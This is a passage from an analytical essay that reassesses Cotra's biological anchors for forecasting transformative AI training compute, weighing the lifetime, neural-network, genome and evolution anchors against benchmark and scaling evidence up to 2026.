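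ARC-AGI-3 comes much closer to the first test. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* as a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it, and scores higher for using fewer actions. When the test appeared in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best models scored under 1%. By November, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), ARC Prize had verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and the model scored 70.3% on the standard setup. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports a score of 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup.

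Models have therefore passed the first test as Cotra worded it. She allowed any amount of earlier practice on other games, so it doesn't matter that companies could prepare for this kind of puzzle. The bigger limitation is that people usually need only minutes to learn one of these games, whereas Cotra was mainly interested in skills that take a person hours or weeks to learn, such as a hard video game or a new branch of mathematics. The score also counts only actions, so a model can do a great deal of computation between moves without affecting its score.

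The fact that training runs have passed the human-lifetime estimate is weaker evidence about the lifetime hypothesis than about what trained models can do. In 2020 Cotra estimated that if a model needed to be a tenth the size of a mouse brain to learn new games as well as a person, training it would cost about $200 million, or 2e25 FLOP at the prices she assumed. Nesov guesses that training an earlier version of Fable took 3e26 FLOP. Companies trained these models for much more than games, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no sign that training a model to learn quickly takes less compute than expected.

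Models have not passed the second test. BabyLM models come close to people on common points of grammar but not on rarer constructions, and they have very little knowledge of the world. Charpentier and colleagues add that models of this size do not reliably learn from examples in a prompt. Their paper cites research finding that the internal mechanisms for this appear only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, about one to two lifetimes of nonstop reading.

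BabyLM has a stricter data limit than Cotra's test. Its larger limit is only about 130 million tokens, while by her count a person could read three billion in a lifetime. A fairer attempt would use three billion well-chosen tokens and something like 1e24 FLOP. If the model had broad language skills, it would be the best evidence yet for the lifetime hypothesis. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that it would fall well short of today's models, but hardly anyone has tried their most data-efficient methods at that scale.

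### A forecast and an existence proof

The evidence since 2020 bears differently on the two ways Cotra thought the lifetime hypothesis could be true. Data savings of five- to seventeen-fold fall far short of what a brain-sized model would need, so the route that depends on training such a model with less data looks no more likely than it did.

The other route, a model far smaller than a brain, looks better. Cotra considered models running at 1e11 or 1e12 FLOP per subjective second, and thought this route quite unlikely because engineers would have to design something much more efficient than the brain. But Llama, at 2.4e12, is only just above her range, and it learned mainly by predicting the next token. Nesov guesses that the Opus 4 models are about the same size. Models of this kind now speed up AI research at Anthropic, which makes her objection much weaker.

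This is a reason to restore some of the weight the lifetime hypothesis lost when large training runs failed to produce transformative AI. The "not yet" calculation left it with about 2%, and raising that to 3% or 4% seems reasonable. Raising the "within two orders of magnitude" weights for the same reason would be double counting, because the success of fairly small models is much of the reason for thinking that the requirement is near.

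Even if this second route leads to transformative AI, the brain will have been a poor guide to the compute required, which would depend on the size of the model and the amount of text. Any closeness to a multiple of the compute a brain uses in one lifetime would be largely a coincidence. The anchor is therefore a weak forecast, whatever weight one gives to the range of compute around it.

The lifetime anchor is much stronger as an existence proof. Every educated adult shows that a physical system can reach human ability with roughly 1e24 operations and a few billion words at most, if it starts with what a baby has and gets a person's experience. A failed training run can't refute this, because it shows only that its methods weren't good enough. An ordinary frontier run of 1e26 FLOP already uses about a hundred lifetimes of compute, and thousands of lifetimes of text if its dataset is as large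 as Llama's. If researchers discovered how people learn so much from so little, companies would already have far more compute than they needed to use the discovery. The anchor gives no indication of when that might happen, and it doesn't include the search for the right starting point, which took evolution more than half a billion years.

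## The neural-network anchors: model size, data and task length

The three network hypotheses held 65% of the weight in 2020 and still hold about that much after the "not yet" update. All three use the same formula, and six years of training runs now make it possible to check Cotra's inputs.

### The formula and two worked cases

Cotra multiplies three quantities:

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K* *P*^α

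*F* is the computation the model performs per subjective second. *H* is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds in one data point. The last term is the number of data points, which grows with the model's parameter count *P*. Her central values are 1e16 for *F*, 3e14 for *P* and 0.8 for α, and a worked example elsewhere in the report uses 1,700 for *K*. A brain-sized model therefore needs

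1,700 × (3e14)^0.8 ≈ 6.5e14 data points

or about two per parameter. In the middle of the short band a data point lasts 32 seconds, and in the middle of the long band it lasts a year:

short: 1e16 × 32 × 6.5e14 ≈ 2e32 FLOP

long: 1e16 × 3.2e7 × 6.5e14 ≈ 2e38 FLOP

The first is about twenty times her published median of 1e31, and the second is about twice her published median of 1e38. The figures can differ because she combined whole probability distributions, and the median of a product need not equal the product of the medians. These differences are small compared with the factor of a million between the two cases, which comes entirely from the horizon.

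The parameter count is derived from *F*. Neural networks perform roughly 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they run. Cotra guessed that a transformative model would run between once every ten seconds and ten times a second, based on how often synapses fire, how fast people talk and read, and how quickly they react. These ranges allow 1e13 to 1e17 parameters. The figure of 3e14 is slightly below the number of synapses in a brain.

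The formula predicts training compute quite well for an ordinary language model of known size. Llama 3.1 405B has 4e11 parameters and runs at 2.4e12 FLOP per subjective second. With a horizon of one second, which is about right for predicting text, the formula gives 8e24 FLOP. Meta used 3.8e25, nearly five times as much. A factor of three comes from the extra compute needed to adjust parameters during training, which the formula as written leaves out, and the rest comes from Meta's use of more text than the formula specifies. The doubtful part of the neural-network anchors is the assumption that a transformative model has to be as big as a brain.

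### Models the size of a mouse brain

Llama is probably about as large as the Opus 4 models. It has about 1/700 as many parameters as the model in Cotra's central case and performs about 1/4,000 as much computation per subjective second.

A mouse has about 1e12 synapses, so by Cotra's conversion its brain runs at about 1e12 FLOP per second. In 2020 she wrote that the framework implied models should be much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, and that this did not seem obviously wrong. Llama has the computing power of two or three mice by the same conversion, but models of about that size now write most of the code at leading AI companies.

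Reasoning models narrow the gap somewhat, because they can make up for a small network by running it many more times. If a model with 450 billion parameters uses a million tokens on a job that takes a person an hour, it performs about 2.5e14 FLOP for each second the person would have worked. That is a hundred times Llama's rate but still a fortieth of Cotra's 1e16. This compute is also mostly used to run the model, and the network that training has to adjust is as small as before.

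These models undermine the assumption that useful general ability begins near the size of a brain. They have not transformed the economy, so they do not prove that a transformative model can be this small. With Cotra's exponent of 0.8, each tenfold cut in model size lowers the compute needed for training about sixtyfold.

### Where the tenfold allowance came from

Carlsmith's report, published by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), concludes that 1e15 FLOP per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain "given the right software". Cotra multiplied this figure by ten because the right software presumably did not exist in 2020.

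In 2026 David Schneider-Joseph questioned the basis for that allowance in a comment that Alexander quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated that human designs were about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, give or take one. Her reference points included dialysis machines, solar panels and the energy efficiency of a graphics chip. Schneider-Joseph argues that most of these have nothing to do with machine learning and would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later.

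The framework treats the training compute requirement as a fact about 2020, then lowers it each year as algorithms improve. Someone using the same reference points in 2000 would have started with about the same requirement, subtracted twenty more years of progress, and predicted transformative AI much too early.

The objection is right about the reference points. In Christiano's comparison, dialysis machines use about a thousand times as much energy as kidneys, and solar panels take about ten thousand times as long as plants to repay the energy that went into them. Neither figure depends on the state of AI. The chip comparison does depend on the date, since Christiano thought the gap was about a thousand times wider in 2000. But that gap concerns hardware and is weak evidence of how well a program uses each operation.

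The objection is weaker against the number Cotra finally used, which was one order of magnitude, not 2.5. According to Alexander's 2022 summary, the first part of her report combined Christiano's comparison with a second one, between AI systems and animals with similar computing power. For example, AlphaStar had about as much computing power as a honeybee and seemed to her about as impressive. This second comparison does depend on the algorithms of the day. It is also very loose, and Alexander wondered which ability was being compared in a bee and a StarCraft-playing AI.

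This loose judgment strongly affects the estimate. Without the tenfold allowance, the short-horizon case falls from 2e32 to about 3e30 FLOP. With an allowance of 2.5 orders of magnitude, it rises to about 1e35. Today's models are better evidence than either comparison, and they suggest that software may need fewer operations than a brain does for writing code and handling text. The tenfold allowance probably adjusts in the wrong direction for that kind of work, though it may still be right for work that models do badly.

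### Why better data scaling lengthens the forecast

Cotra assumed that the data needed for training grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.8. In DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla experiments, the exponent was close to 1, so a model ten times as large needs roughly ten times the data, instead of the six times or so that Cotra's exponent implies.

In the comments on nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the researcher Jacob Hilton worked out what the paper's findings meant for the anchors. In his example, a transformative model 100,000 times larger than current ones would need ten times more compute than Cotra's report had estimated, since 100,000^0.2 = 10. This would delay the forecast by a few years. Cotra's central model is only about 1,700 times the size of GPT-3, so its correction is closer to fourfold.

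The same discovery also reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, because a company can train a smaller model on more data. It raises the anchors framework's compute estimate only because the framework fixes the model's size based on the brain, and training a model of that size on more data takes more compute. nostalgebraist describes the framework as always requiring a model that takes enough compute to train, however good the models that take less become.

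Holding model size fixed makes sense if one believes that the brain is about as small as a generally intelligent system can be, and that evolution trained it about as well as possible. The success of much smaller models makes that hard to believe. Holding performance fixed is now the better choice, and it makes Chinchilla a reason for shorter timelines. The calculation then no longer uses the brain, so the forecaster has to specify what level of performance is enough.

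Neither reading changes the weights much. As nostalgebraist points out, Cotra's wide range of exponents already included 1 and higher values. Measurements in other fields also vary widely. In *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a researcher at Epoch AI reviews them and still thinks there is a more than 50% chance that data should grow in proportion to parameters. But the researcher suspects that many of the published exponents are wrong, even though world-class teams measured them.

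### Two meanings of "horizon"

The effective horizon is easy to confuse with METR's *time horizon*. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes, and the figure for the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

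METR's horizon describes what a model can do after training, while Cotra's describes how soon feedback arrives during training. The two can differ greatly for the same model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) puts GPT-4's METR horizon at 4 minutes, but GPT-4 was trained mostly to predict the next token, which gives feedback within about a second.

Alexander's conclusion in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that the "seconds" anchor is ruled out depends on treating the two as one. To refute the short-horizon hypothesis, a company would have to train a brain-sized model on quick feedback and find that it was not transformative. Nobody has trained a model with anything like 3e14 parameters on 2e15 words of text.

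If anything, METR's results favour short horizons. Cotra listed several ways quick feedback might produce skill at long tasks. One was that a model might learn a rule that works at any length. For instance, a model trained on additions of increasing size should eventually learn arithmetic and handle numbers longer than any it has seen. Models trained mostly to predict text can do hours of programming, which looks like an example of this. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability, better recovery from mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use, none of which obviously requires feedback that takes hours to arrive.

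The measured tasks are mostly software tasks that a computer can score, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. But long horizons would matter most for work that can't be scored automatically. The same paper points to a large gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. If a model were equally likely to fail in each minute's worth of work, its 80% horizon would be only about a third as long as its 50% horizon. An AI that has to work unsupervised needs a success rate much higher than 80%.

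Alexander also doubts the "years" anchor, and his argument here is better. Most projects can be divided into parts that take less than a year, and the average employee at an AI company may not stay that long, so a series of workers with shorter horizons can evidently complete a long project. This argument is also about the length of tasks, and it applies to training only if someone can judge each part before the whole project finishes. That is often possible in programming, but less often in, say, choosing a research direction.

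### Reinforcement learning on longer tasks

Since late 2024, companies have trained their models more heavily with reinforcement learning, in which the reward may come only after many steps. If training compute rose in proportion to the horizon, this training should have required a very large amount of compute.

Under the formula, a model with 450 billion parameters needs about 3.6e12 data points. If each took an hour, training would take roughly 3.5e28 FLOP. An ordinary frontier run uses about 1e26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning, which is enough for an average of only about ten seconds per data point. The run is equivalent to 60 to 700 times as much compute on the 2020 scale, but those gains come from pretraining, and 2020 methods would have needed a bigger model or more text to match them, not longer waits for feedback. The models now speeding up AI research have therefore had a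 short average horizon, even though some of their training tasks were long.

The average horizon can stay short because a model may need few long examples. Cotra illustrates this with an agent that has to learn both how to move its body and which way to go, where the reward for going left arrives only after 10,000 steps. Learning to move is complicated but gives immediate feedback, while "keep going left" is a very simple rule. If learning to move took a million data points and learning the direction took ten, the average horizon would be about 1.1 steps.

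Experiments with reinforcement learning support this picture on a small scale. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws*, a post by Hilton, discusses a study of video games and a toy version of recognising handwritten digits, in which the researchers could vary how far ahead the learner had to look. The number of examples needed was the sum of two parts:

examples = *a* + *b* × horizon

The first part depends on the task but not on the horizon. If *a* is a thousand times *b*, stretching the horizon from 1 step to 1,000 only doubles the data, whereas Cotra's formula would multiply it by a thousand. Hilton cautions that long tasks also have rare rewards, a difficulty the toy task did not include. The study also found that the amount of training needed varies greatly between environments, as Cotra had assumed.

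*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* similarly concludes that, in practice, a company can do most of the training on short tasks and only a little on long ones, so applying the formula with the length of the final task overestimates the compute. Estimating each phase of training separately would be better, but nobody knows how much of each phase a given skill needs.

The answer depends heavily on that mix. Cotra considered a rule in which a fraction *q* of the data goes to one-second skills, the same fraction of what remains goes to ten-second skills, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes, at the top of the short band, if *q* is 0.8, and 4.4 years if *q* is 0.2. She also considered that a small but fixed share of training might have to be long. If 1% of the data needed horizons of a year, the average would be nearly four days, which is in the medium band however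 efficient the other 99% is. Current models have worked with much less than that, but they may be missing whatever the long examples would have taught them.

### Whether a transformative model has to learn efficiently

In 2020 Cotra thought efficient learning was likely to be the missing ability. An AI that replaced workers across the economy would have to learn new jobs about as quickly as people do, and an AI scientist would have to absorb new ideas with little human help, because people could not keep up with it. Gradient descent had been in use for decades without becoming dramatically more efficient, so she doubted that researchers would soon write a learning rule as good as a person's.

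The alternative was meta-learning, which means training a model to be good at learning. Evolution did this to animals over many generations, which is the main argument for the long-horizon hypothesis. The need for long horizons could also explain why meta-learning had achieved so little by 2020, since models were too small and their training horizons too short.

The first of Cotra's two changes in 2022 was to give separate weight to the possibility that scaling up language models to roughly the size of a brain would be enough for transformative AI. The original short band had a median horizon of 32 seconds, while a pure language model has a horizon of about one second. The shorter horizon cuts the central estimate from 2e32 to about 6e30 FLOP, and would cut the published median from 1e31 to about 3e29. Cotra allowed for reinforcement learning after the text-prediction stage, as long as it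 needed far less data, and companies have trained their models in roughly this way since.

Companies can test this part of the short-horizon hypothesis soonest. If algorithms have improved threefold a year, a training run of 1e27 FLOP is equivalent to 7e29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is already above the new median. It is uncertain whether anyone has trained a model with that much compute.

Second, because she had lowered the bar to automating AI research, she no longer required the first transformative systems to learn efficiently. She had seen little evidence that the compute needed for meta-learning was falling, and she expected efficient learners to come later, after less efficient coding models had greatly accelerated research.

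The strongest reply is that research doesn't stay close to the training data for long. Every useful result changes what the next experiment should be, and a researcher who has spent six months on a project knows many things that nobody wrote down. Small changes to network designs and training methods are easy to search through, but they may run out before they produce an AI that can do other sciences. The limits METR found on what AI can contribute by itself at Anthropic are consistent with this objection, but also with a lack of reliability.

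A company can work around this problem, though. A model can keep notes and reread them, and the company can train the next version on everything the last one did. The organisation can therefore learn even if each model learns slowly, and a company that releases several models a year can repeat the process with each release. This is probably enough to speed up AI research a good deal. It looks less adequate for the 2020 definition, which requires AI to take over unfamiliar work in thousands of workplaces that keep poor records.

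*Foom & Doom 1* takes the objection much further. It argues that real general intelligence depends on a fairly simple method that nobody has discovered, that the brain proves such a method exists, and that large language models will not lead to it. Accepting this argument is not a reason to move weight to the long-horizon network, because the essay expects the new method to need surprisingly little training compute, which would make the estimates from all three network hypotheses too high. The need for efficient learning favours long horizons only if companies achieve it through meta-learning.

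### Moving weight from long to short

The evidence on horizons supports taking weight from the long-horizon network and giving most of it to the short one. The amount to move depends on how probable the abilities of today's models would be under each hypothesis. Models whose average training horizon was seconds can now do hours of skilled work and speed up research. Suppose this is three times as probable if short horizons are enough as if long ones are necessary, and twice as probable if medium ones are enough. Nobody has measured these ratios, and they are modest because the successes are concentrated in work that computers can score. If efficient learning is required, the successes are weaker evidence about the missing ability, and a ratio of 1.5 for both short and medium horizons seems more reasonable.

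| Hypothesis | 2020 weight | After "not yet" | Efficient learning not required at first | Efficient learning required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon network | 20% | 17% | 25% | 19% |
| Medium-horizon network | 30% | 32% | 32% | 35% |
| Long-horizon network | 15% | 16% | 8% | 12% |

In the last two columns, the three neural-network anchors still have a combined weight of 65%. Both columns start from the "not yet" weights to avoid counting the success of current models twice.

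Algorithmic progress creates a similar risk of double counting. Cotra expected researchers to find better ways to shorten horizons over time, and thought horizons of a few minutes were more plausible by 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. Reinforcement learning on written-out reasoning is one such method, and the sixfold yearly rate already includes its gains. Someone who uses that rate to convert today's runs to the 2020 scale should therefore move less weight towards the short horizon. The slower rates from pretraining mostly avoid this double counting.

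The evidence on model size calls for a different correction, which lowers the compute requirement in all three hypotheses and so makes the absence of transformative AI stronger evidence against the short-horizon one. For a model of Llama's size with a 32-second horizon, the formula gives only 2.5e26 FLOP, well below the 2020 equivalent of an ordinary frontier run. If that combination were enough, transformative AI should already exist, so the model has to be larger or the horizon longer. Cutting Cotra's central model size by a factor of ten, and its compute requirement by a factor of sixty, leaves the short-horizon network with 13% after updating on "not yet", instead of 17%. The same ratios of three and two then raise it to 20%, its weight in 2020, with 34% for the medium horizon and 9% for the long one. With this correction, weight still shifts away from the long horizon, but the short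 horizon may not gain any.

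## The genome and evolution anchors: what natural selection's work implies

The genome and evolution hypotheses are both based on natural selection. Each had 10% of the weight in 2020 and has about 11% after the "not yet" update.

### A brain from 750 megabytes

The human genome has about three billion base pairs. Each has one of four possible values, which takes two bits to record, so the whole genome fits in 750 megabytes. Cotra treats each of those 7.5e8 bytes as one adjustable parameter. She keeps the brain-sized model, at 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, and assumes that each data point lasts between one and 32 years, with a midpoint of about five years (1.7e8 seconds). One data point per parameter then gives

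1e16 × 1.7e8 × 7.5e8 ≈ 1.3e33 FLOP

Her data formula for ordinary networks gives about 29 data points per parameter at this size, which raises the total to nearly 4e34. Her published median of 3e33 is between the two totals.

An ordinary brain-sized network has 400,000 times as many parameters as the genome anchor assumes. But natural selection favoured some genomes over others rather than adjusting an animal's synapses one by one. Each genome guided the growth of a brain, which did the rest of its learning during life. Perhaps researchers could search a space about as small as the space of genomes.

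Taken literally, this means that researchers using 2020 methods could design such a compact network within two to five years. Cotra was very doubtful. Ordinary networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they run, while this one would perform more than ten million per parameter every second. Designing a network with so few parameters would be much closer to ordinary programming than machine learning usually is, because the designers would have to know much more about how a brain works. If it were easy, researchers would already have done it to save compute. Gradient descent might also fail to find good solutions with so few parameters.

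Leading systems since 2020 have not moved far toward the genome design, which does much more computation per parameter. Reasoning models come closest because they run the same parameters over and over. If the 450-billion-parameter model considered earlier uses a million tokens on work that would take a person an hour, it performs about 550 FLOP per parameter for each second of the person's time. The genome design would need more than 20,000 times as much. In the BabyLM experiments with recursive networks, extra passes through the same layers stopped helping after 16 passes.

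Cotra found a looser reading more plausible, in which the network can have an ordinary number of parameters and the genome only indicates how many of its training examples have to be long. The skills whose value takes years to show would then amount to about a genome's worth of information, and the model would learn everything else from quick feedback.

Results since 2020 fit the general idea but not the number. The abilities of today's models suggest that the share of long examples can be small. But 7.5e8 examples of five years each add up to nearly four billion years of experience, and companies have trained today's models on far less. The success of these models suggests that far fewer long examples will do, which favours the short- and medium-horizon network hypotheses over the genome hypothesis. The genome hypothesis would regain support if an ability that models still lack, such as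 learning a new job over several months, turned out to need a limited number of very long training episodes.

In 2020 Cotra's main evidence against both readings was a calculation about mice. A mouse's genome is about the same size as a person's, so a model that learns like a mouse should also need about 7.5e8 data points. She assumed a model running at 1e11 FLOP per subjective second and video games that take an hour to learn:

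1e11 × 3,600 × 7.5e8 ≈ 2.7e23 FLOP

That would have cost less than $3 million in 2020, yet nobody had a model that could pick up unfamiliar games as people do. Training an ordinary network to do the same would have cost about $200 million, so nobody should have been surprised that no such model existed.

This argument is weaker than it looks because its two cost figures rest on different data assumptions. The $200 million figure assumes 3e9 parameters with about 22 data points each, while the genome figure assumes one data point per parameter. Applying the same data formula to both raises the genome figure to about $77 million. The two hypotheses then differ by a factor of about three, and the failures before 2020 hardly distinguish between them. A better reason to doubt the genome hypothesis is that nothing since then has supported its particular number. That number is also imprecise, since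 a byte of DNA is not obviously equivalent to a parameter, and Cotra notes that a careful version would estimate how much of the genome concerns the brain.

### Adding up every nervous system

The evolution anchor is a length of time multiplied by a rate of computation. Nearly all animals have neurons, so Cotra dates the first nervous systems to about 600 million years ago, when animals separated from other complex life. That is about 2e16 seconds, which she rounds to 1e16.

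Tiny worms dominate the rate. Between 1e20 and 1e22 nematodes are alive at any time. The best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, and Cotra assumed that each worm performs 10,000 FLOP per second:

1e21 nematodes × 1e4 FLOP per second = 1e25 FLOP per second

1e25 FLOP per second × 1e16 seconds = 1e41 FLOP

The brains of everyone alive today perform nearly as much computation, about 7e24 FLOP per second, but for almost all of the period there were far fewer people or none.

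Cotra spent less time on the evolution hypothesis than on any other. She expected engineers to improve on nature but left the median at 1e41 for two reasons. The count might be too low, since it leaves out the forerunners of neurons and the chemistry of DNA in very simple animals. A large reduction would also have put the median below the long-horizon network's 1e38, which would have been odd because the evolution hypothesis is meant for people who expect training methods to work less well than the long-horizon hypothesis assumes.

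Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, made an earlier, higher estimate. They assumed 1e19 insects, each with the 1e5 neurons of a fruit fly, and multiplied by ten to include other animals, for a total of 1e25 neurons. Simulating these for a billion years with a very simple neuron model, at 1,000 FLOP per second per neuron, would take about 3e44 FLOP. A more realistic model takes at least a thousand times as much computation, and a more abstract one up to a thousand times less.

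### A limit from the Earth's energy

Ahuja and Schmidt tried to put a firmer limit on the figure by building on Ege Erdil's method, which treats the Earth as a computer with a fixed energy supply of 4e24 joules a year. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as the Landauer limit, so the energy supply limits the number of operations. After rough deductions for the inefficiency of real systems and for energy that evolution never used, Erdil arrived at 1e45 FLOP over a billion years.

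Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the physical minimum with the efficiency of a human being. They divided the energy a person eats in a day by the computation the brain performs in that time, at about 1e15 FLOP per second, to get the energy used per FLOP. Most of the energy that reaches the Earth never powers a nervous system, so they argue that the average joule must have produced less computation than a joule of human food does. This gives an upper bound of about 2e40 FLOP, a fifth of Cotra's figure. Counting only the energy the brain uses raises the bound to 6e40.

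Their report doesn't fully explain these numbers. A body that uses 100 watts to support 1e15 FLOP per second gets 1e13 FLOP from each joule. At that rate, 4e24 joules a year for a billion years would yield 4e46 FLOP, more than two million times their bound. They must have made large further deductions, presumably for energy that never reached a living thing. Erdil deducted only two to three orders of magnitude for that, which would leave the limit well above 1e41. Ahuja and Schmidt also warn that converting energy into FLOP this way may be fundamentally flawed.

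| Estimate | What it counts | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and Schmidt, best guess | Earth's energy, at a human body's efficiency | 2e37 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, upper bound | The same, with generous assumptions | 2e40 |
| Cotra | Nervous systems, mostly of nematodes | 1e41 |
| Shulman and Bostrom | Neurons, mostly of insects, in a simple model | 3e44 |
| Erdil | Earth's energy, with deductions from the physical limit | 1e45 |

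Moving the anchor from 1e41 to 2e40 would make little difference to a hypothesis whose distribution is about five orders of magnitude wide. Moving it to the best guess of 2e37 would matter more, because that is below the median of the long-horizon network.

### Ten seconds of evolution

If evolution ran at 1e25 FLOP per second, a training run of 1e26 FLOP matches ten seconds of it. Adjusting for better algorithms since 2020 raises this to between ten minutes and two hours. Cotra made the same comparison in 2020 with AlphaStar, whose training matched less than one second of evolution. If capability depended only on compute, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first tiny, jellyfish-like animals with neurons. Ahuja and Schmidt remark that GPT-4 should have been about as capable as the most advanced nematode. Today's models, however, do expert-level mathematics and write most of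 the code at leading AI companies.

A commenter on *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* goes too far in treating this as a refutation of the hypothesis, on the grounds that a theory based on evolution's total compute completely fails to account for the success of deep learning. The hypothesis is about the total compute needed to train a transformative model, and abilities need not appear in the order in which animals acquired them. Mathematics might take little compute and efficient learning an enormous amount. But someone who still believes the hypothesis now has to assume something like this, which makes the hypothesis less likely than it was.

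There are also good reasons to expect training to take less computation than evolution did. Each step of gradient descent adjusts every parameter in a useful direction, while natural selection acts on one noisy result per animal, the number of its surviving offspring. Even within biology, learning is much faster than selection. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* estimates that a brain making two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, compared with one for selection.

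Natural selection was also not aimed at intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that larger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, and that learning does little for an animal that predators will soon kill. Much selection acted on contests between parasites and immune systems. Selection also repeatedly removed the same lethal mutations. Cotra adds that population sizes depended on how many animals a habitat could support, and were probably far larger than an efficient search would need. Engineers could avoid most of this waste, but Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether that would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

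The search would still take a lot of compute if it left out the worms. Fewer than ten million humans were alive at a time before agriculture. Ten million brains running at 1e15 FLOP per second for the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees would have performed about 2e36 FLOP. This is an overestimate, because earlier brains were smaller, but it suggests that matching the compute of today's runs would take better search methods as well as fewer animals.

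Selection does not have to be so inefficient. *GO-EA in the light of SGD* (2023) shows that one class of evolutionary algorithms is, in certain settings, formally equivalent to stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, and that it works on large networks. The argument for a lower requirement therefore depends on how wastefully selection worked on Earth, not on a proof that selection is always worse.

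### What models get from human text

Comparing a training run with ten seconds of evolution leaves out where the training data came from. Language models learn from text written by people, who had evolved brains and thousands of years of culture to draw on. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* describes the same process in people, where each generation gives the next better material to learn from. A model gets proofs, programs and explanations without repeating the search that produced the people who wrote them. Its success is therefore weak evidence of how much compute it would take to produce intelligence from nothing.

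Systems that learn without human examples are a better test, but the clearest cases are narrow. OpenAI had teams of agents play hide-and-seek against each other in a simple simulated world. Over many games, the agents developed strategies and counterstrategies that nobody had taught them, but they learned only that one game. Cotra describes this as a very small-scale version of the competition that may have driven the evolution of intelligence.

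However, Cotra asked for the least compute that would be enough with 2020 algorithms and any amount of training data, so the system would not have to learn from nothing. Plenty of human text existed in 2020. If learning from it avoids most of evolution's work, the requirement is below evolution's total, and the evolution hypothesis is wrong as a forecast. The point about text therefore explains why the hypothesis fails more than it defends the hypothesis.

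Natural selection's work supports the evolution anchor only if transformative AI needs something that text doesn't convey. The best candidate is the ability to learn efficiently, which people inherit at least in part and can use without being able to explain. Llama's training text holds up to 3e14 bits and a genome only 6e9, but the text contains very little about how to grow a brain that learns like a child's. Anyone who thinks efficient learning is essential, and that neither text nor a better learning rule will provide it, has a reason to keep some weight on the evolution anchor.

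### The missing environment

Animals evolved in a world that already existed, but a company repeating the process would have to simulate one. Cotra's estimate of 1e41 FLOP includes only the computation done by nervous systems. Jennifer Lin's review, as summarised by Ahuja and Schmidt, lists what else a rerun would need: a complex environment, bodies to connect the brains to it, and a range of possible brain designs as wide as the one evolution explored.

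The compute needed to simulate the environment depends almost entirely on how much detail it needs. Nuño Sempere proposed two reference points, the computer game Minecraft and a simulation of the Earth's atmosphere. Ahuja and Schmidt calculate that running either for a billion years would take between 5e27 and 4e29 FLOP, which is negligible next to 1e41 FLOP. But each figure covers only one copy of the simulation, which all 1e21 animals would have to share. At the other extreme, the blogger Meandering Moose allowed one FLOP per second for every atom and reached 1e60 FLOP, and Ahuja and Schmidt think even that allowance is probably much too small.

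If the environment got as much compute as the nervous systems, the total would only double. That extra 1e25 FLOP per second would provide 2e10 for each square metre of the Earth's surface, but only 1e4 for each nematode, no more than the worm's own nervous system uses. Leaving out the environment is therefore a minor omission if a shared, fairly coarse world is enough, but a serious one if every worm needs realistic surroundings.

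Shulman and Bostrom expect that an artificial environment that rewards abstract reasoning would evolve intelligence more efficiently than a close copy of nature. This is plausible, but nobody knows how simple such an environment could be. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to specify the least detailed world that might work, and found it hard to make progress. They also noted that any answer would be speculation about what might produce intelligence. The evolution figure would then lose its main attraction, which is that it is based on a process that did produce intelligence.

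### Luck that only its products can observe

Evolution's success in producing general intelligence on Earth may also be misleading. *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* suggests thinking of evolution as running on many planets and producing general intelligence on only a few. Shulman and Bostrom imagine an extreme case where human-level intelligence appears on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. Everyone who evolves to think about the question still lives on one of those planets. Our own existence therefore can't show that 1e41 FLOP would usually be enough.

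The weight this deserves depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. The self-indication assumption favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. There are far more observers if intelligence evolves easily, so the assumption gives the extreme case a negligible probability almost regardless of the evidence. Some philosophers see that as a reason to reject it. The main alternative is to reason as if one were a random member of some group of observers, such as all evolved intelligent beings. All of them find that intelligence evolved on their planet, so that fact doesn't show how easily intelligence evolves, and one has to look for evidence that not all of them would see.

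Some abilities evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses still developed memory and tool use, as crows and elephants did on other branches. Getting from simple nervous systems to fairly clever animals therefore probably didn't take extraordinary luck. But all these animals inherited neurons from the same source, and only one line reached human-level intelligence, so luck could still have been essential to either of those steps.

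The physicist Brandon Carter used timing to argue that intelligence is rare. It took about four billion years to evolve on Earth, which can support life for perhaps five and a half billion. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we should probably have appeared earlier. If it usually takes far longer than a planet stays habitable, the few planets where it does evolve would still be habitable at the time, as Earth was.

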